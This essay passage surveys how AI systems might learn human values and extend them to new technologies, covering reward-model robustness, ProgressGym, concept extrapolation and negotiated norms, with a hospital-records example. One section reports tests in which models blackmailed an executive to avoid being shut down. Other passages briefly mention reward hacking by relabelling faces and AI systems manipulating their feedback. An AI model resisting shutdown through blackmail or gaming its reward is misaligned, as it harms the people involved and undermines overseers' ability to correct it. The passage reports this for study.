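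A model's accuracy is also weak evidence of which principles it has learned. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) illustrates this with a choice between running over one person and running over four. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who believes in duties that good consequences can't override, would both say that killing four is worse. But the utilitarian may approve of killing one person to save four, while the deontologist won't. A model could agree with both on every familiar comparison and still have learned either principle, just as Taft's and Brandeis's readings of the Fourth Amendment gave the same result for every search before the telephone.

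### Preference models outside their original context

Reward models are also trained on narrow judgements, and are much more common than systems like Delphi. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against each other on one scale. Preferences change over time and between contexts, so a preference recorded in one context gives little assurance of what people will prefer in another. A defender of reward models could answer that a good enough model would also learn the reasons behind people's preferences, and would then detect when those reasons no longer applied. Whether existing models do this is an empirical question.

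The available tests are mostly discouraging, like Siththaranjan and colleagues' results on jailbreaks. In 2023, Joshua Clymer and colleagues built 69 tests in which a reward model learns from one kind of example and has to judge another. Models given standard training didn't reliably learn to reward answers that followed instructions, and they tended to favour answers that resembled internet text.

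Reward models scored lower on two 2025 benchmarks that changed the test material. reWordBench rewrites questions and answers in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. Leading reward models became much less accurate on the rewritten versions, and some did worse than guessing. On RewardBench 2, which uses new and harder questions, models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop is because most of the new questions have four possible answers instead of two, so guessing is right only a quarter of the time.

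These tests change the wording or the type of question, while the world stays the same. They are still relevant to changes in technology, since a model that reverses its ranking when someone rephrases a question has presumably learned something about wording that has nothing to do with what people value. But training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores also made them more robust to other kinds of rewriting, so some of the fragility may come from how developers train these models and could be fixed.

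Pitis and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). They give the model a description of the context along with the two answers, and divide its error into mistakes about which context applies and mistakes about what people prefer in that context. One way to write this is as follows. Let $p_z$ be the true probability of context $z$ and $P_z$ the probability that people prefer answer A in that context, and let $q_z$ and $Q_z$ be the model's estimates. The error in the overall prediction is then at most

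$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_z |p_z - q_z| + \sum_z q_z\,|P_z - Q_z|.$$

Suppose people choose a flu shot 95% of the time if the virus is circulating and 5% of the time if it has died out. A model that has learned these rates, but puts the chance that the virus is circulating at 99%, will predict that people choose the shot about 94% of the time. If the virus has died out, the right figure is 5%. The whole error comes from the model's estimate of whether the virus is circulating, so correcting that estimate removes the error.

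This example, which makes context look like a very good answer to the averaging problem, assumes that the model already knows what people would prefer without the virus. Pitis and colleagues tested a similar case with a dataset that gives each question two possible answers and two contexts, each favouring a different answer. They found that existing models did better with the context but didn't take full account of it. A model they trained on the dataset did better than GPT-4 and a much larger open model on the datasets they tested. They also experimented with profiles of a user's tastes, such as one describing someone who wants precise, factual answers and has little interest in personal anecdotes.

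In later work, models produce more of the context themselves. In 2025, for example, researchers at DeepSeek trained a reward model to write criteria for each question before it judges the answers. People can inspect these criteria and object to them. But somebody still has to notice what is relevant. If the context describes a new drone taxi's speed and price but leaves out its noise, it won't help a model allow for the noise.

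### Models of past and future opinion

If people's judgements change with their circumstances, a model might learn how they change. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues created *ProgressGym* (2024) to test this idea. They worried that AI systems trained on present opinion would reinforce it and preserve its moral mistakes. To stand in for people of the past, they used nine centuries of text to produce 18 language models, each reflecting the writing of one century.

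The framework sets three tasks. In PG-Follow, a system has to keep up with values as they change from century to century. In PG-Predict, it has to anticipate the next change before seeing evidence of it. In PG-Coevolve, the system also influences the people it is learning from, so it has to avoid reinforcing its own past output. Ordinary alignment methods have no way to represent time and can't attempt these tasks, so Qiu and colleagues supplied some simple methods that can. One kind keeps updating as new judgements arrive, and another extrapolates from past changes. In its simplest form, extrapolation assumes that the latest change will repeat itself:

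$$\hat v_{t+1} = v_t + (v_t - v_{t-1}).$$

If 20% of writers condemned some practice in one century and 45% in the next, extending the trend gives a forecast of 70% for the century after that. This method might work well for a moral change that is already under way, but it can't predict the effect of a new machine. It would have predicted no change to the old doctrine on airspace in 1946, because there was no earlier change to extend.

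The historical models also have weaknesses as evidence. Most people in the thirteenth century left no writing, so a model trained on that century's texts mainly reflects the opinions of a small literate group. The models are modern ones trained further on old texts, so they may retain some modern attitudes. Qiu and colleagues call their aim "progress alignment", but even a perfect forecast of how values will change wouldn't show that the change is an improvement.

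In 2025, Qiu and three colleagues examined the risk of entrenchment directly in a paper called *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They describe a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then train on what the users write. A small invented model shows what such a loop does to an average. Suppose a system gives everyone the average opinion $\bar x$, and each person moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it:

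$$x_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar x.$$

The average never changes, but each round multiplies the variance of opinion by $(1-\alpha)^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, only 12% of the variance is left after ten rounds. If people started out overrating leaded petrol by 0.5 on average, they would still overrate it by 0.5 on average, but they would agree much more closely. Anyone who had worked out that it was harmful would have moved about two thirds of the way back to the common view.

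Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop with language models and looked for it in records of real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models. They found that the diversity of what people wrote fell suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts this, but the falls could also have happened because new versions attracted different users or encouraged people to use them for different tasks. The evidence that such a loop could happen is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has already narrowed people's values.

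### Prediction and motivation

An optimist can reply that models have improved enormously since Delphi, and that the best evidence concerns general language models instead of systems trained on moral verdicts. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with the average ratings of American participants and found a correlation of 0.95. The scenarios came from published research, so some may have been in the model's training data. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with more than 105,000 American participants in total. Its predictions of how much each treatment would change people's answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The correlation was 0.90 for the unpublished experiments, which couldn't have been in its training data.

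Hewitt and colleagues' result is impressive because it concerns how answers change with circumstances, which a stored average can't capture. It also fits the Delphi result, where a little extra training of a general language model was nearly enough. On this view, models learn concepts such as harm and fairness from all of human writing, including science fiction and philosophy about machines nobody has built, and can apply them to new cases much as people do. A model trained on writing about the purposes of property law might well have proposed a limit on the ownership of airspace.

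The evidence has two gaps. A high correlation with average ratings can't reveal errors that the raters share. The experiments also asked present-day Americans about the present-day world. A harder test would train a model only on text from before some technology existed, describe the technology to it, and compare its judgements with what people later thought. Researchers including the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth announced suitable models in December 2025, the earliest trained only on text written before 1913. Such a model could be asked about the contraceptive pill or wiretapping. But a new technology can change people's values, so a model might fail the test by correctly applying the values of 1913.

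A model that passed every test of this kind could predict what people would think of an action, but this wouldn't determine what a system containing it would do. Delphi only labels actions. To make stories more considerate, Jiang and colleagues had a second model write possible sentences and used Delphi's scores to select among them. Human judges rated the results 12% to 31% better than those from the strongest alternatives on measures such as care and fairness. Delphi's predictions affected the stories only because the researchers had built a program that acted on them, and they could have used the same scores to choose the cruellest sentences.

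In a general language model, prediction and action are harder to separate, because the same network does both. Training on human preferences is meant to make the model act in line with the human judgements it can predict, and in ordinary conversation it mostly does. But a model can still act against judgements it predicts correctly. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which 16 models from several companies managed email for a fictional firm. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Models from every major developer blackmailed him in at least some runs, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of its runs. Some models described blackmail as unethical in their reasoning before going ahead.

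Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options and said it hadn't seen this behaviour in real use, so the rates don't show how often it would happen elsewhere or how later models would behave. Still, better predictions of human judgement would not have helped in those runs, because the models had already predicted correctly that people would condemn blackmail.

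## Proposals for carrying values into new circumstances

A system that acted on the human judgements it could predict would still need a way to handle those that a new technology had made outdated. Researchers have proposed at least five ways, which differ in what the system keeps when circumstances change: people's reasons, their concepts, a habit of asking them, the norms they agree on, or the dispositions they evolved. Few experiments have tested any of these, so the case for each rests mainly on argument.

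### Keeping the reasons

People know a lot about each other's values without having seen them acted on. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably wants other things, such as staying healthy. He proposes that a program should make inferences in the same way, starting from the values people have revealed and a model of what they believe causes what. It would infer from Miriam's flu shot that she wants to avoid the flu, and from that wish how she would value things she has never had to choose, such as a new antiviral drug.

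The forward step uses his impact term, the difference an outcome $o$ makes to something else the person cares about, $x$. In its simple form it is

$$\mathrm{Impact}(o,x) = [V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)] - [V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)],$$

which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Impact}(o,x) = [V(x) - V(\neg x)] \times [P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)].$$

The impact of $o$ on $x$ is how much the person cares about $x$, multiplied by how much they think $o$ changes its probability. Suppose a quiet night is worth 20 more to someone than a disturbed one, and they believe a drone route over their house would cut the chance of a quiet night from 90% to 60%. The impact is 20 × (−0.3) = −6, even if nobody has judged a drone before. If a quieter model cuts the chance only to 88%, the impact is −0.4, whereas a stored verdict that drones are bad would be the same for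 both models.

De Font-Reaulx wants the probabilities to describe what $o$ would cause, not what it would be evidence of. People carrying umbrellas are evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas doesn't cause it. The sum of impacts can also count an effect twice. If noise matters only because it keeps people awake, a list that includes both noise and lost sleep counts the lost sleep once directly and once through the noise.

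This proposal deals well with rules that have outlived their purpose, such as the rule that landowners own the air up to the edge of the universe. De Font-Reaulx also argues that it makes people's attitude to unprecedented catastrophes easy to infer, because these would damage nearly everything people care about. The proposal is less helpful when a concept no longer settles the case, as with the patient on the ventilator, because the formula requires a probability that the patient is alive. If people's basic ends change, the program has to learn them again.

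De Font-Reaulx raises an objection to his own proposal. Someone might smoke only because they wrongly believe it is harmless. A program that uses the smoker's beliefs will help them smoke, while one that uses the true probabilities will work against what they currently want. He leaves open which the program should use. For most outdated rules, the true probabilities seem the better choice, since few landowners can have wanted to own the upper atmosphere for its own sake.

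A more serious problem is that people may not know the reasons for their own rules. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, argue that people find it hard to tell which of their community's rules matter for cooperation and which are arbitrary, because others punish breaches of both. They also cite research showing that people pass on useful skills without understanding why they work. For example, someone who soaks bitter cassava for days because their mother did may not know that soaking removes cyanide. A program that asked why they soak it would record respect for custom as the reason, which would not help in judging a machine that skips the soaking.

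In the cassava case, the person still wants not to be poisoned. A program with that goal and a chemist's beliefs would reach the right answer, because chemists have identified the poison. It is much harder to find out what a rule about courtesy or inheritance prevents, and a program that found no purpose might wrongly conclude that there was none.

### Extending the concepts

Armstrong's approach focuses on the concepts people use to express their goals. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when those concepts break down as a system's picture of the world changes. Concept extrapolation extends them to the new picture. A concept can have one natural successor, as when physicists carried the concept of energy over into relativity, or several. The old idea of temperature,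 for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel.

In Armstrong's toy example, an AI system learns its reward from labelled pictures. The word "happy" is printed on every picture of a smiling person, and "sad" on every picture of an unsmiling one. The system then gains the ability to change the text. If it has learned to value the word, it can earn its reward by printing "happy" over miserable faces. Armstrong wants it instead to detect that the expression and the text can differ, and to produce two candidate goals, one for each.

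Knowing which candidates to produce is difficult. Armstrong describes a simpler task in which each picture shows two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label. Unlabelled pictures can narrow down the candidates. If many of them show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "go by the upper digit" and "go by the lower digit". If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different candidates become useful. Similarly, a program would learn from unlabelled reports of wiretaps that trespass and invasion of privacy can occur separately, but not which of them people had objected to.

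Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a benchmark based on the happy and sad faces. A harder test is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the coin is always at the far right during training. Agents usually learn to run right, and ignore the coin when someone moves it. In a 2023 paper, Armstrong and colleagues reported that an agent using concept extrapolation solved this problem without new reward information from the altered game. This is a success, but the developers ran the test themselves, in a game where everybody knows the right goal. Armstrong treats such tests as a way to build theory, and doesn't claim that a method for classifying pictures would align a powerful system.

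Once a system has several candidates, it can hedge between them. One rule Armstrong mentions is to add their logarithms. Suppose the system can't tell whether people want happy people or videos of happy people, and has a fixed budget to divide between them. If it maximises $\ln a + \ln b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts it spends on each, it spends half on each. Maximising a plain sum of results would put the whole budget into whichever was cheaper, presumably the videos. The logarithmic rule wastes half the budget but still leaves many people happy. With ten candidates, however, the right one would get only a tenth of the budget, and if it weren't among them it would get nothing. Armstrong therefore thinks most of the difficulty lies in producing a good candidate.

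Concept extrapolation addresses cases that an old concept no longer settles. Armstrong cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful example from morality. But people call that extension successful by the standards it helped to create. A program in 1776 could have listed votes for women as a candidate extension, but it would have had trouble finding evidence at the time that this was the right one.

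The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that a concept can be extended in too many ways. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. One extension is that they always will, and another is that they will want it high until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and low from then on. Both fit everything the person has done so far. Once the blockchain reaches that length, the two extensions are exact opposites, so averaging them gives zero and the system would ignore the balance.

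Armstrong replied that a real reversal should leave traces, such as a plan to cash out on a certain date. Without such traces, he expects the strange extensions to cancel out, because for every extension in which the person comes to want the opposite, there is another in which they come to care twice as much. He would also penalise complicated extensions. If asked, people would say they don't want their values to reverse for no reason, and he would count that as evidence too. He compared the problem to induction in science, where we also ignore theories in which the laws of nature suddenly reverse.

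This answer works for the blockchain, because everyone agrees that its length is irrelevant. Armstrong accepts that human judgement decides what is relevant, but new technologies are often controversial because people disagree about what is relevant. Taft thought it mattered that the police had not entered anyone's home, and Brandeis didn't. A penalty on sudden reversals would not have determined which of them a program should follow.

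### Asking people again

A system that can ask people how they would extend their concepts has less need to predict it. A narrow learner, which helps people with their current subgoals, could keep asking them as conditions change. Christiano gives three arguments on Arbital that this approach would achieve more than it seems to.

His first argument concerns instrumental goals, such as keeping people in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and working out what people want. These goals are useful for almost anything people might want, and a system could use all its ingenuity to pursue them without information about what the resources were ultimately for. Its users would not necessarily fall behind competitors, and they could decide later how to use what it had gained. The system would need a robust idea of "meaningful control", but it wouldn't have to resolve questions on which people's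 intuitions conflict.

Another proposal is to define an outcome as valuable to the extent that a person would judge it valuable after deliberating with a program's help, plenty of time and a large group of advisers. A program that can't infer what someone wants for the distant future may still be able to help them think about it. Many errors in deliberation, such as losing track of an argument, defeat the person's own short-term aims, so a narrow learner could help correct them.

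Christiano calls the third argument bootstrapping. People who work with AI assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans. If so, help with their short-term goals could be all they need, because one of those goals can be to make a better long-term plan.

This approach handles changing ends more easily than the others, because the system follows the new answers. It also lets people decide what an old concept should mean in a new case. But their judgement may fail in the new conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites arguments by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. It adds that oppressive or addictive surroundings may shape preferences without making them better informed. Alice's assistant could ask her every day whether she was content with fast food, and after it had soothed her worries she would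 say yes. Ignorance causes a similar problem. A system that had asked drivers about leaded petrol every year from the 1920s might have received much the same answer for forty years.

Christiano's deliberation argument partly addresses this problem. Advisers who investigated exhaust fumes might have discovered the harm from lead much sooner. Deliberation helps less with Alice, who would already be contented when she began it. She originally asked the assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food, which suggests another remedy, asking people before the change how to treat what they say afterwards. But if the earlier and later answers conflict, someone has to choose between them, and asking Alice again would only produce another answer from her earlier or later self.

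Armstrong calls asking people a practical stopgap that suits present systems but won't work in the end. Christiano is unsure that narrow learning is enough, because a sufficiently clever machine could make far better long-term plans than any person, and these would go well beyond correcting mistakes that people can easily recognise. He still expects effective narrow learning to make very capable systems significantly easier to control.

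### Negotiating norms

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes giving up the search for a function that represents people's values in every situation, and instead having each system follow norms that the people it affects have negotiated for its role. On this view, much existing training already works roughly this way. Raters who judge how well an answer follows instructions are judging it as an answer of that kind, rather than reporting everything they want from life. Reward functions learned from such ratings therefore suit narrow tasks, and combining many of them would still give only a collection of narrow solutions.

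A general assistant would follow the norms of a good assistant. It would not assume that someone's preferences in one context carry over to another, it would help people understand their options but leave hard choices to them, and it would refuse to harm others. For systems that affect many people, the relevant parties would agree on standards, as people have done with the rules of the road. Some parties could have more influence than others on particular questions. For example, copyright holders might have a veto over a system that reproduces their work, even if most users would enjoy the result.

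Leibo and colleagues support a similar approach, picturing society as a patchwork quilt. They reject the assumption that reasonable people would eventually agree about values given enough time and information. In their account, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together even when people's values remain far apart. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but unacceptable from a technical support assistant running on the same model. They therefore want AI systems to have much more information about their setting and to keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Communities would shape the norms of the systems they use, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority.

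Norms are open to renegotiation, so this proposal can respond both to changed ends and to concepts that no longer settle a case. But when something new appears, someone has to decide which norm governs it. A drone taxi might come under the norms for traffic, aviation or neighbours. Leibo and colleagues recognise that norms clash at the boundaries between communities, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and rely on institutions to manage the conflict. Institutions can be slow. The U.S. Supreme Court took 39 years to overturn *Olmstead* in *Katz*, and a system in use during those years would have had to decide whether wiretapping was a search.

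*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers several replies to the related worry that the parties may never agree. One is to use the norms people would agree on if they negotiated. This avoids the delay of real negotiations, but it requires a program to predict people's judgements about a new situation, which negotiation was supposed to make unnecessary. A better reply is that many systems hardly affect anyone except their users, so different groups can follow different norms. Where systems do affect outsiders, people may find it easier to agree on a few minimum standards than on how to rank every possible outcome.

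Leibo and colleagues also deny that their view is relativist. They argue that although norms vary between places, researchers can rigorously study how people learn norms and settle conflicts. This defends the methods more than the results. They acknowledge that arrangements can be stable because of coercion, self-interest or inertia, so a norm may keep the peace for a long time and still be unjust. They also expect powerful AI systems to try to manipulate the feedback they receive. They propose designing feedback that grows stronger under attack, which describes what a solution would have to do but not how to build one.

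### Returning to evolved dispositions

If opinions and norms change too easily to guide a system, one could look for something that changes more slowly. Roger Dearnaley does this in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which proposes an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Dearnaley objects that nobody knows whether this extrapolation leads to a single answer. He would define human values as humans' evolved preferences about outcomes, including a liking for flowers and mild weather and a sense of fairness.

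Identifying these preferences would be a very large research project, and AI systems that were already nearly aligned would do most of the work. Dearnaley supports evolutionary psychology as a starting point, but admits that much of it currently consists of plausible stories that are hard to test. The research would produce a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. Killing everyone would rank far below almost anything else, but many trade-offs between individual freedom and group cohesion would have no fixed answer. An AI system could use any utility function consistent with the ordering.

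Some of the dispositions might depend on a person's environment. For example, if people who grew up in dangerous societies consistently gave more weight to cohesion, Dearnaley would include that condition in the definition of their values.

Evolved dispositions are stable enough for a system to rely on when opinions shift, but evolution fitted them to an environment too. Dearnaley gives the example of the human taste for sugar and fat, which was useful to hunter-gatherers and now contributes to diabetes and heart disease. He suggests that societies let people do as they like when little is at stake, but that people want help resisting their instincts when the stakes are high. He would therefore have AI systems consult people about something close to CEV when instinct and environment are seriously mismatched. A commenter replied that this makes the proposal continuous with CEV rather than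 an alternative to it, and Dearnaley conceded that his title was an oversimplification.

Another commenter objected that evolved values conflict and include tribal loyalty and a drive for dominance, while concern for all humanity is a late development. Dearnaley answered that he would count only what the great majority of people share, and that in a world with nuclear weapons it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. I think he is right about nuclear weapons, but his argument appeals to consequences and overrides the disposition he started with.

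The same tension appears in his argument that people are mistaken to give AI systems moral weight, because the tendency to do so evolved for dealing with other evolved beings. A commenter replied that a sentient being's suffering matters regardless of how the being came to exist. Resolving this disagreement requires choosing between a moral intuition and its evolutionary function, and Berker said evolutionary theory can't settle that kind of question.

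### The proposals applied to hospital records

An example makes the differences easier to see. Many hospitals have shared patients' records with researchers after removing the names. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed how weak this protection could be. She found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a dataset without names by matching his date of birth, sex and postcode to a list of voters. Suppose new software can identify a fifth of patients from almost any detailed record, and a hospital wants advice on whether to keep sharing. If people made their narrow judgements before the software existed, nearly all would say that sharing records without names is fine, and averaging their judgements would give the same answer.

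A program that had stored people's reasons would recalculate. Suppose that research based on the full records is worth 1 unit to the average patient, and that being identified does them 50 units of harm. When the chance of being identified was 0.1%, sharing was worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. At 20%, it is worth 1 − 10 = −9. The hospital could instead make researchers work on its own computers, which would halve the value of the research but keep the chance of identification at 0.5%. The program would recommend this option because it is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

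Suppose a new law stops employers and insurers from using the records, and the harm of being identified falls to 2. Sending the records out is then worth 0.6 and using the hospital's computers is worth 0.49, so the program would go back to sending them out. But the harm falls this far only if patients mainly feared losing a job or their insurance. If they dislike strangers knowing about their illnesses, it stays near 50.

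Concept extrapolation would start from the word "anonymous", which used to cover both records without names and records that nobody could trace. The software separates the two meanings because it can trace records without names. A cautious system would try to satisfy both meanings, probably by publishing only totals for large groups. The law against misuse would not change this advice, because the records would still be traceable.

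A narrow learner would ask the patients. If 80% agreed to continue, it would share the records of that 80%. It would share more records if people became so used to exposure that they stopped objecting.

Under negotiated norms, who receives the records matters more than the records themselves. Leibo and colleagues adopt the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit its setting. University researchers who promise not to identify anyone might therefore receive the records, while an advertising company with the same software might not. If patients' groups and researchers disagreed about whether a drug company should receive them, a regulator or court would have to decide.

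The evolutionary approach gives the least definite advice. People in small bands presumably knew who was ill, so perhaps humans evolved to worry about their reputation among people they meet, and to feel little about a distant computer. Even if that guess is right, it doesn't settle how much the computer should matter. But Dearnaley strongly advises against irreversible choices. Nobody can reliably recall records once others have copied them, so the hospital would pause sharing while people thought about it.

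| What the system keeps | Advice to the hospital | What would change the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Let researchers use the hospital's computers | A law that removed the harm patients feared |
| Concepts | Publish only totals | Evidence that people cared about only one meaning of "anonymous" |
| A habit of asking | Share the records of patients who agree | Different answers from patients |
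| Negotiated norms | Share with researchers but not advertisers | A new agreement or a court ruling |
| Evolved dispositions | Pause sharing | A way to recall the records, or a settled view after reflection |

Asking patients why they mind being identified could help the hospital estimate how bad identification would be for them and learn which meaning of "anonymous" mattered to them. It would also give the regulator better grounds for a decision. But many patients may never have considered whether they objected to the exposure itself or only to the harm it could cause, because removing names had seemed to prevent both. In answering, they would partly be making a new decision about what to value.
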